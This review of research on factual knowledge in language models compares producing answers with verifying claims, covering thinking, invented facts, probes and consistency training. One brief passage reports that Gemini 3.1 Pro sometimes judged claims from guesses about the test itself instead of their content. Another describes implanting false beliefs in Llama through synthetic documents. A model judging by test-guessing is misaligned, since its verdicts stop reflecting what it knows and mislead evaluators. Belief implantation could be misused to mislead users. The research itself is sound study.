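In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model encodes but does not directly recall, and less than 20% of the facts it does not encode. Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gains 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gains 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cuts the gap between the two from 9 points to 2.

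It is not obvious why thinking should help with simple facts like these, which require no chain of steps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make replies more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right; it might let the model infer the answer from other facts; or it might help the model recall what it has stored. They reject the first explanation for models trained to think, because thinking also makes these models more likely to get nearly all eight replies right. The first explanation does fit the Gemma3 models, which think only when prompted to. With thinking, the three larger ones are more likely to get at least one reply right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. The researchers favour better recall over inference because most of the gains are on encoded facts, though a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related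 facts it would need to infer it.

The 40–65% is somewhat too high, because it counts facts that fail without thinking and pass with it but does not subtract those that go the other way. Some borderline facts would also have passed on a second attempt without thinking. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) provides a better control by giving models up to 100 attempts at each question, both with and without thinking. It tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 simpler questions built from templates. Thinking still increased the share of questions with at least one right answer, nearly doubling it in some cases, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

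Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the thinking contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. With its normal thinking it scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler provided most of the single-attempt gain. Writing the phrase only once helped less. But very long filler was counterproductive, and over many attempts no amount of filler matched real thinking.

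The content of the thinking also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. To test this more widely, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed only those that tied the answer to the question, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. It did much better with these facts than with filler of similar length. However, the right name could still appear among the remaining facts, and where it did, the model could recognise it instead of having to recall it unaided.

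The same process may explain why thinking nearly closes the gap on reverse questions. Gekhman and colleagues note that models often list candidate answers while thinking. A model that cannot recall Paterson's band from his name could list several Scottish bands and recall the members of each, in effect writing its own multiple-choice question. Nobody has tested this directly on WikiProfile, but it fits both the forward recall that Lin and colleagues describe and the large gains from thinking on reverse questions.

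A model can recall false facts while thinking, and these make its final answer less likely to be right. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

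Training can also improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning models do not produce their best reasoning on trivia questions by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, improves it. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first trained models to write down linking facts that helped a separate, unchanged model answer, then trained them to answer questions themselves. After training on one set of multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 51.2% to 59.5% on TriviaQA, a set of simple trivia questions it had not trained on. Both scores were obtained with step-by-step reasoning and up to ten retrieved triples, none containing the answer, so they don't measure parametric knowledge alone. RECITE, an older method that needs no training, reached 57.4% by prompting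 the model to write out relevant knowledge before answering.

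## Invented facts followed through training

Page views are only a rough proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and training open models on them. They tested the models in both formats while the models learned these facts, then while they trained on other facts, and finally while they learned changed versions of the original facts. The models could verify a fact before they could produce it, and they retained the ability to verify it better during later training. After learning a changed fact, they could produce the new answer but still accept the old one.

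### Known exposure

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FictionalQA* that it is hard to count how often a real fact occurs in a model's training data. When a model fails a question about a real fact, it may have seen the fact a thousand times or never. No text outside the experiment mentions the invented name Hoibalbali, so a model that produces it must have learned it from the training sentences, and the researchers know exactly how many of those the model has read. A model can still guess an invented fact that sounds natural enough. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore tested the questions about their own invented events on a strong model that had not seen the documents, and scored multiple choice only on the questions that model could not answer.

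Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre used 25 facts in each of six categories (medicine, politics, religion, science, society and societal bias). Each fact had ten paraphrases, giving 1,500 training sentences. They trained eight models, a small one (three to four billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families.

The training data contained neither test format. It consisted of plain statements placed on the user's side of a chat, and the training did not include practice in replying. This makes the comparison between the generative and verification tests fairer, because practice with questions or verdicts would have favoured the matching test.

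The generative test asks for the cure and checks whether the reply contains "Hoibalbali". String matching works well here because an invented name has no synonyms and rarely appears by chance. When a second language model graded the replies, its grades were about the same. The missed matches that Cacioli found in trivia grading therefore explain little of the gap in this experiment.

In the verification test, the model is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked, in separate prompts, whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of questions to filter machine-written data. A model that answers "True" to everything gets one of the two right. But the pair cannot detect a model that believes whatever answer it sees, because such a model will consistently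 say that the answer is correct and that it is not incorrect. The verification test therefore also includes control questions about whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. The models' accuracy on these stayed close to its starting level throughout training, so they had not begun to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for anything.

The controls do not show whether the model has learned that Hoibalbali and Blue Striped Axzazari belong together. It can reject Hoibalbali for malaria because it knows how doctors treat malaria, and it might accept Hoibalbali for Blue Striped Axzazari only because both names are familiar from training. Pairing Hoibalbali with another invented disease from the training set would test this, but the published list of test questions has no such pairs. The researchers left them out because there is no definite answer to whether an imaginary drug cures another imaginary disease. That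 is true of cures, but a relation that allows only one answer, such as a person's birthplace, would avoid the problem. The missing test matters in practice because some of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on fiction may be relying on the general character of the fictional text instead of the individual facts.

### Verification comes first and lasts longer

All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. This order held in nearly every category, so it does not come from averaging over easy and hard topics. With enough exposure, production caught up with verification. A generation-verification gap on facts would then occur for facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times. Researchers can't tell from the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, when either ability appears, so they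 have to test for both.

Part of verification's lead comes from the scoring. A model that knows 40% of the facts and guesses on the rest will score 40% when it has to produce the answer and about 70% when it has to judge claims true or false. Verification accuracy will therefore reach most levels sooner, even if the underlying knowledge is the same.

The order of names in the training sentences could also matter. If most of the sentences about Hoibalbali mention the drug before the disease, then "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" is a reverse question, which Berglund and colleagues found very hard for models. The verification prompt avoids this problem because it supplies both names. Separate results for each order would show how much of the early gap comes from the reversal curse.

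In the second phase, the models trained on about 1,000 sentences of real facts from T-REx, the Wikipedia-based collection that LAMA used, and saw none of the invented facts. The researchers started this phase from several points in the first. As the models became worse at predicting the original sentences, they lost the ability to produce the invented answers at about the same pace. Verification declined less, and after production had collapsed it levelled off before reaching the bottom, even though the models kept getting worse at predicting the original sentences.

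Other experiments suggest that a model can stop producing a fact it still stores. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps, which seems too fast for the knowledge to have gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Recall of old facts collapsed when a model began to train on new ones, then recovered as training continued, without the model seeing the old facts again. Recall later declined more slowly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in networks trained on an artificial grammar, where fine-tuning quickly suppressed what the networks generated while their internal representations drifted slowly.

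Newer facts may interfere with recall of older ones. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned twenty facts one after another. After training on repeated statements, it failed every question about some facts, and 225 of its 327 wrong replies about them contained material from a fact it had learned later. After training on varied examples, it failed every question about only three facts, and almost none of its wrong replies contained material from later facts. A verification prompt includes the old answer, so a newer one is less likely to displace it. This would explain why verification declined less, though the fact that it declined at all suggests that some of the knowledge also faded.

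### The old answer survives the update

In the third phase, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained the models on changed facts, in which the same question had a new invented answer. The models learned to produce the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they could accept both the new one and the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. A generative test cannot detect this state because the model gives only one answer, and neither can a test that asks the model to verify only the new claim.

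Accepting both answers is a mistake only for some relations. A disease can have two cures, and the update sentences stated the new one without withdrawing the old, so a careful reader might accept both too. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) makes such changes explicit by having a language model write a news story that gives a cause for the change and presents the old answer as outdated. A second prompt checks that the story makes clear which answer is current. Repeating the third phase with texts like these would show whether the model still accepts the old answer because training failed to remove it or because the update sentences never said it was wrong.

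The amount of training probably matters too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B using 40,000 varied documents per fact, compared with ten sentences here. For most plausible falsehoods, the model maintained the falsehood through a four-turn debate with another model and usually failed to find the error in a text that repeated it. The training was less effective for blatant falsehoods. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The two formats can therefore disagree even after heavy training, if the new claim conflicts with enough of what the model learned earlier.

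*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) gives examples in which a batch of unrelated updates made a model revert to the answer it had given before an edit. A correct answer immediately after an update is therefore weak evidence that the old answer is gone.

### Deployed models

Nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models train on, so Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre used press coverage as a stand-in for exposure in training. They tested three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 on three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024. The press widely covers the first kind, closing values of the S&P 500 share index, and gives less coverage to the second, NBA basketball scores. The third kind was winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery, which few people write about after the draw. The researchers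 made false statements by changing the index value by up to 2%, changing basketball scores by one to ten points, or altering two of the five main lottery numbers.

The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact, in percent, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The gap is balanced accuracy minus the share of answers produced correctly. The last column gives the gap expected if a model knew only the facts it could produce and guessed on all the other claims. If such a model can produce a share k, its balanced accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2 and the gap is (1 − k)/2.

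| Model | Answers produced | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Balanced accuracy | Gap | Gap expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 36 | 73 | 28 | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 71 | 46 | 63 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 49 | 71 | 39 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 17 | 83 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 25 | 82 | 20 | 19 |
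| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 44 | 67 | 31 | 32 |

The raw gap is wider in the smaller models, which learned partly by imitating larger ones (distillation), and the researchers conclude that distillation widens it. But for every model except Nano, guessing alone predicts the gap to within about two points. A smaller model knows fewer facts, so it guesses more often, and guessing raises its score only on claims. The averages provide no evidence that these models recognise more facts than they can produce.

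An average across different kinds of facts can hide a real gap on one kind when a shortfall on another cancels it out, and basketball facts show such a gap. Guessing also does not fully explain the acceptance rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts 17% of false statements and Flash Lite accepts 44%, while their acceptance rates for true statements differ by only four percentage points. Distillation seems to preserve the tendency to accept true statements better than the ability to reject false ones.

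Nano's balanced accuracy was 39%, below the roughly 50% that ignorance alone would give, because it accepted false statements more often than true ones. Some prompts asked whether a statement was *incorrect*, and a tendency to answer "False" to that question might produce such a result.

### Two people disagree about a basketball score

Suppose that Alice and Bob remember different final scores for an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. When asked for the scores of games from that year, GPT 5.4 gets 50% right. It accepts 80% of true scores and rejects 88% of false ones. If it judges Alice's score and Bob's score in separate prompts, and the two verdicts are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

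| Verdicts | Calculation | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score accepted | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's score accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Both rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The researchers compare this with asking for the score directly, which they describe as a coin flip. That slightly understates how useful the direct question is, because a wrong score from the model will rarely be the one Bob has in mind. The direct answer supports Alice half the time and usually supports neither of them the other half. Verification raises Alice's share from 50% to 70%, but it sometimes supports Bob.

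How often Bob wins depends on the assumption of independence. A model that knows a game's score will accept the true score and reject the false one, so its verdicts on the same game should be related. Suppose instead that the model knows the scores of 68% of the games (the 80% of true scores it accepts minus the 12% of false ones) and accepts any score for the remaining games with a probability of 37.5%. This gives the same two published rates, but Alice now wins about 75% of disputes and Bob about 7.5%, three times his share under independence. The model accepts both scores or neither in more than a quarter of disputes under independence and about a sixth under this alternative, so those disputes have no winner. Showing the model both scores together and making it choose one would avoid these ties.

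The 68% is also higher than the 50% of scores the model could produce, so guessing does not explain the whole gap for these games. The 18-point difference is uncertain because there are only 50 games from each year. The difference may also reflect partial knowledge. A model that has learned only that the home team won narrowly can reject a score in which the visitors won by eight.

The test format can change how far apart two models appear to be. The researchers compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on basketball scores, looking only at games where one model was right and the other wrong. GPT 5.4 was the right one in 6.6% of these cases when the models had to produce the score, and in 34.5% when they were shown the true score and had to judge it. Gemini 3 Flash did better in both formats, but the models look much closer on the second test than on the first.

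### More reasoning, and declining to answer

For each of the six models, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium changed the share of answers the model produced by about one point at most. This is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that thinking helps recall, because they compared thinking with no thinking, and a model on low effort already thinks a little. There are also few related facts that a model could list to help it recall a basketball score.

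More reasoning did change the models' verdicts on claims, but in different directions. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, and 57% of false ones, up from 46%. Its balanced accuracy improved from 63% to 67%, but its criterion moved from about −0.2 to about −0.8, which means it leaned much more towards answering "true". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepted fewer statements of both kinds and no longer leaned towards either answer, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

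The models also differed in when they declined to answer. GPT 5.4 Nano declined most open questions about the less-covered facts, which was sensible, since it answered none of the open questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often on harder material, and the two smaller Gemini models never declined. None of the six models declined to judge a claim. A model that declines in one format and guesses in the other will show a gap between the formats even if it knows none of the facts.

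Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes based its verdict on assumptions about the test. In one reply about a 2002 lottery draw, it accepted the numbers, reasoning that statements in prompts like this are often accurate. In another, it rejected them, reasoning that such specific numbers were probably made up to test for hallucination.

### How close the false answer is

All the false-alarm rates above depend on how the researchers made the false statements. They tested this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States, by asking whether a certain song held a certain rank in a certain week. The false claims used either a random song from the top ten or the song that held the same rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected the songs from neighbouring weeks less often than the random ones. After allowing for the year and the number of weeks,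 the odds of a correct rejection were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five.

The researchers interpret this as a sign of the multi-verse state in deployed models, since each week's chart replaces the last. The evidence is mixed. Superseded answers should come from past weeks, and GPT 5.4 did confuse past weeks more than future ones, but Gemini 3 Flash confused the two about equally, which looks more like uncertainty about dates. Last week's chart also remains true for last week, so a model that remembers it doesn't need to unlearn it.

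The two models also tended to accept the same false statements. They both accepted the same 17.2% of the false basketball scores, 2.3 times the share expected if their errors were independent. Both models are evidently more likely to accept some false scores than others. A second model would therefore catch fewer of the first model's errors than its own error rate suggests.

The training experiments are limited to single-step facts, and a question that joins two facts would mix recall with reasoning. The models also learned the invented facts after their original training was complete, from short sentences that each stated one fact plainly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre expect the effects to be at least as strong with the messier text of ordinary training. This is uncertain because Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models improved least at answering questions when they trained on structured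 lists of facts, and learned more from varied documents. Varied text might therefore bring a model's ability to produce a fact closer to its ability to verify it sooner than ten plain sentences do.

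## Ranking a thousand candidate answers

Guessing alone can produce a gap between scores on open questions and scores on true-or-false claims. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using the same candidate answers in every test and measuring only how well the model ranked them. Models ranked the answers better when judging them than when producing them. A classifier trained on the models' internal states (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) ranked them better still.

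### Knowledge as a ranking

Each question has a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and a scoring method gives every answer a number. The measure, K, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher number:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answers are "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT", and the wrong ones are Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, which makes six pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. A scoring method gives "Canberra" 0.50, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.10, "Canberra, ACT" 0.06 and Perth 0.04. "Canberra" scores higher than all three wrong answers, but "Canberra, ACT" scores higher only than Perth, so K is 4/6, or 0.67. An ordinary test would count this fact as known because the top answer is right. Gekhman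 and colleagues also use a stricter measure, K*, which is 1 if every right answer outranks every wrong one and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 in this example.

A random ranking gives a K of 0.5 on average, however many answers there are. K also stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so a general leaning towards "True" doesn't raise it. By contrast, *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's outputs, reports the average score that a classifier gives to correct answers. Like a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, that average would rise if the classifier gave higher scores to everything.

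### Three scores for the same answer

The first score is the probability that the model produces the answer when asked the question. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time), so longer answers tend to score lower. The researchers also tried a version that corrects for length.

The second score comes from claim verification. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, and an instruction to reply "A" if the answer is correct or "B" if it is incorrect. The score, which the researchers call P(True), is the probability of "A" when only those two letters are allowed.

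The third score needs access to the model's internal states. The researchers run the model on the question and the answer, then pass its internal state to a linear classifier, usually called a probe. The probe computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability that the answer is right.

The table shows all three scores for one real question, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma-2-9B. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

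| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

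The classifier ranks the six answers perfectly, but it gives even the best one a probability below 0.5, so it would reject all six at the usual threshold. The "True" score loses one pair because "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and K counts a tie as a failure. Giving half credit for ties, as many ranking measures do, would raise its K from 0.63 to 0.69. Counting ties as failures probably lowers K more for this score than for the others, because a model that accepts most answers gives many of them probabilities close to 1.

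### Results for three models

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection built from the knowledge graph Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues chose four relations whose answers are hard to guess and easy to grade: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions, each on about 1,700 questions.

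For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples. They added the reference answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. A hand check of 1,080 grades suggested that Qwen found nearly all the right answers, whereas exact string matching would have found only 19–40% of them, depending on the relation.

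"True" scoring beat production scoring in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and the classifier beat both every time. On average, the classifier's K was 40% higher than that of the best score based on the model's outputs, a difference the researchers call hidden knowledge. The difference was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma, and the average implies about 49% for Mistral.

These percentages depend heavily on how low the weaker score is. K cannot exceed 1, so a 57% advantage requires a weaker score of 0.64 or less. On at least one of its four relations, Gemma must have scored in that range, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. Its large gap is therefore partly due to how badly it judged answers when asked.

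All the scores rank the same candidates, with the same grades and the same chance level. This design rules out easier distractors, more lenient grading and lucky guesses as explanations for the gaps in earlier experiments.

But the way the researchers built the list puts production scoring at a disadvantage. Nearly every wrong answer is on the list because the model produced it. For 56% of the questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 samples, so the production score will almost certainly rank the only right candidate low. Including wrong answers from other models would show how much this matters. The comparison between the classifier and "True" scoring doesn't have this problem, because the researchers used neither score to build the list.

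### Right answers the models never produced

For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. For 7.2% of the questions, the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. These cases resemble the facts that Calderon and colleagues found models could reproduce only from the original passage.

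Luck is unlikely to explain so many cases. Judging by the numbers in the grading check, the models gave more than 200 different answers to a typical spouse question, so a random ranking would put the single right answer first about once in 200 attempts.

However, the reference answer is also a tidy Wikidata name, while the other candidates are whatever the model wrote. The classifier may have learned to score tidy names higher, because its right training examples exactly matched Wikidata and its wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's replies more erratic. A tidy name alone should rarely be enough to rank first, since many of the wrong answers are also well-formed names. Adding some wrong Wikidata names to each list would show whether tidiness affects the ranking.

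"Never produced" applies only to direct answers, because the prompts asked for only the answer and the models could not think first. Thinking might have recovered some of the missing answers, as it did in *Thinking to Recall*, where Gekhman and colleagues used relations chosen in the same way. Of their three models, the one weakest at direct answering gained the most, which they take as a sign that it had more hidden knowledge.

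The classifier was much less useful for getting better answers. The models' most likely answer was right for 21.2% of the questions. Letting the classifier pick from the samples raised this to 23.7%, although the samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions. When the researchers made sure that every list contained a right answer, the classifier picked one for 32.0%. It still ranked a wrong answer first on about two-thirds of the questions, so the models' hidden knowledge is far from complete.

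### What the classifier has learned

A trained classifier might recognise test facts that it memorised from its 2,000 training questions, in which case its results would reflect its own knowledge instead of the model's. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that appeared in both sets. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, so that the classifier could not learn of a marriage from a question about one spouse and recognise it in a question about the other. Halving the training data made little difference, which also suggests that the classifier was not relying on memorised facts.

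It could still have learned to detect familiar questions instead of right answers if the right answers in its training data had come from questions the model knew and the wrong ones from questions the model didn't know. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on pairs of answers to the same question, using only questions the model had answered correctly.

This precaution matters because much of what classifiers find in a model's internal states is about the question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Classifiers that used another model's internal states did about as well as those that used the model's own, mainly because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions. When only one model was right, the model's own states had a small advantage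 on factual questions and none on mathematics. K compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot affect their ranking.

It is harder to separate what is true from what the model believes. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested four models on questions about mathematics and film actors, and looked at right answers that a model rejected when asked and wrong answers that it endorsed. Simple classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. This happened in all eight comparisons in which a classifier trained only on correctness in one subject was tested on the other.

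The classifier in *Inside-Out* could easily have the same problem. It was trained on questions the model had answered correctly, where the model's beliefs usually match the truth, so few training examples could teach it to distinguish the two. But it ranked answers better than the "True" score did, so it was not merely copying the model's stated judgements. It may be a more precise measure of what the model believes, which would still count as evidence of knowledge when the belief is true. Lu selected cases where the model was confident in its judgement, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are.

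A classifier may also rely on surface features of the answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a classifier picked a right answer from four samples on 34 of 39 questions. A selector that saw only features such as length and whether the answer was complete did so on 35. Most of the sets contained an obviously unfinished answer, and avoiding it was often enough to pick a right one. However, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that word frequencies and text length could not account for its classifier's results. Short names contain fewer surface cues than long solutions, but a classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers would be a useful control for *Inside-Out* too.

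### Lost at the threshold

A model may appear ignorant only because its threshold for saying "yes" is in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

The researchers then measured the margin by which the model's raw score for "YES" exceeded its raw score for "NO". The margin was always positive but usually larger for valid conclusions. Its AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion has a larger margin than a random invalid one, was 0.89. (AUC is much like K, except that it compares items across different questions.) A classifier trained on the model's internal states reached an AUC of 0.96. In signal detection terms, the model had good sensitivity and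 an extreme criterion.

Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, even though the researchers always set it using logical structures different from those they tested. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins so that about half fell on each side of zero. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores.

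This is a good reason to record probabilities as well as replies. The Llama model that accepted nearly every knowledge-graph claim might have given noticeably higher probabilities to the claims it knew. But a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because its "True" score has no threshold. That score increases with the margin between "A" and "B", so the classifier had already beaten the baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend.

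Another of their results may explain some of the gap. When they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the larger models sometimes attached the letters to the wrong verdicts. The AUC of one model's margin fell to 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Gekhman and colleagues also asked their models for letters. Those models cannot have reversed the letters in general, since "True" scoring beat production scoring everywhere, but occasional mix-ups would have lowered the "True" score without affecting the classifier. Repeating the test with words, or with the letters swapped, would show how much the choice of letters lowered that score.

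The two experiments also test different abilities. The prompt contains everything needed to judge a logical conclusion, but a model has to recall who made a bus. The classifier's tiny advantage in Qwen3-8B therefore doesn't show that its advantage would be as small for facts.

### Do the two scores agree?

K compares each score with the truth. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead compared production and verification scores with each other. They argue that a consistent model should give higher verification scores to the answers it is more likely to produce, including answers far down its list. Gemma-2-2B often fails this test. For example, "fruit" is its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

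To measure agreement, they correlated the log-odds of each answer in the two formats, across all the candidates for all the questions. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Gemma-2-2B scored 76 on a test of categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, and 19 on TriviaQA.

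Those two figures are not comparable, because the TriviaQA test contained only right answers. When a test has both right and wrong answers, two accurate scores will correlate simply because both separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Among the true category statements alone, the correlation was 55. TriviaQA still looks much worse, but the gap is smaller than the one between the headline figures.

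The researchers then trained models to make the two scores agree. They showed the models pairs of items and rewarded them for giving the higher probability of "Yes" to whichever answer they were more likely to produce. They report that this closed the gap by 31.8% on average, but the figure is an average gain of 31.8 points in the correlation, not a reduction of about a third in the accuracy difference between the formats.

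The answers did not get better when agreement increased. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, where every proposed answer was correct, so the model should have accepted them all.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Right answers accepted before | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 57 | 64% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13 | 70 | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19 | 65 | 64% | 0% |

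The training rewarded only the order of the scores, so nothing kept the probability of "Yes" above one half. It also made verification follow production, although verification was the better indicator of correct answers in *Inside-Out*. Training production to follow verification improved the correlation less. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because production probabilities are better calibrated, meaning they more closely match how often the model is right.

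Perfect agreement may be the wrong goal. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good verifier should accept both, but a model asked for an example will nearly always say helium. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, propose a correction. They imagine an agent that gives only answers it believes are right when asked for a right answer, and only answers it believes are wrong when asked for a wrong one. Suppose it is 99% sure that each gas is noble. Asked for a noble gas, it names helium 40% of the time when it believes helium is noble, and oganesson 0.1% of the time when it believes oganesson is. Asked for something that is not a noble gas, it names each gas at the same rate as before, but only when it believes that gas is not noble.

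| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 | 99 |
| Oganesson | 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 | 99 |

The agent is 400 times as likely to say helium as the other gas, but the ratio is 99 for both, which equals the odds it gives to each being right. The correction works perfectly only if the agent favours common answers equally in both situations, and real models may not.

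One test asked Gemma-2-9B for members of categories. Dividing each answer's production score by the answer's probability when the model was asked for a wrong answer raised the AUC of these scores from 0.67 to 0.81 and their correlation with the model's verification scores from 32 to 48, without any training. *Inside-Out* used the same model but corrected production scores only for length. Some of the advantage it found for "True" scoring may therefore come from right answers that the model recognises but would rarely say, such as "Volvo Buses" instead of "Volvo".

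## Entailment tests that supply a premise

Production and verification test whether a model can tell what is true, whereas an entailment test measures only whether it can tell if a premise supports a hypothesis. For example, a model that knows Canada's capital should answer "true" when given only the sentence "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". It should still answer "no" when asked whether "Ottawa has cold winters" supports that sentence, because cold winters give no reason to think a city is the capital.

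### Truth and support

Combining true and false hypotheses with supporting and unrelated premises gives four kinds of item.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does the premise support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's parliament sits in Ottawa, the national capital | Ottawa is the capital of Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Ottawa has cold winters | Ottawa is the capital of Canada | No | Yes |
| Canada moved its capital to Toronto last spring | Toronto is the capital of Canada | Yes | No |
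| Toronto has cold winters | Toronto is the capital of Canada | No | No |

Only items like the two middle rows can show which question a model is answering. Suppose a model knows all the facts and can do the task, but answers from memory half the time. It will get every item like the first and last rows right, and half of the others. It will therefore score 75% on a test with equal numbers of all four kinds, but 95% if nine-tenths of the items are like the first and last rows.

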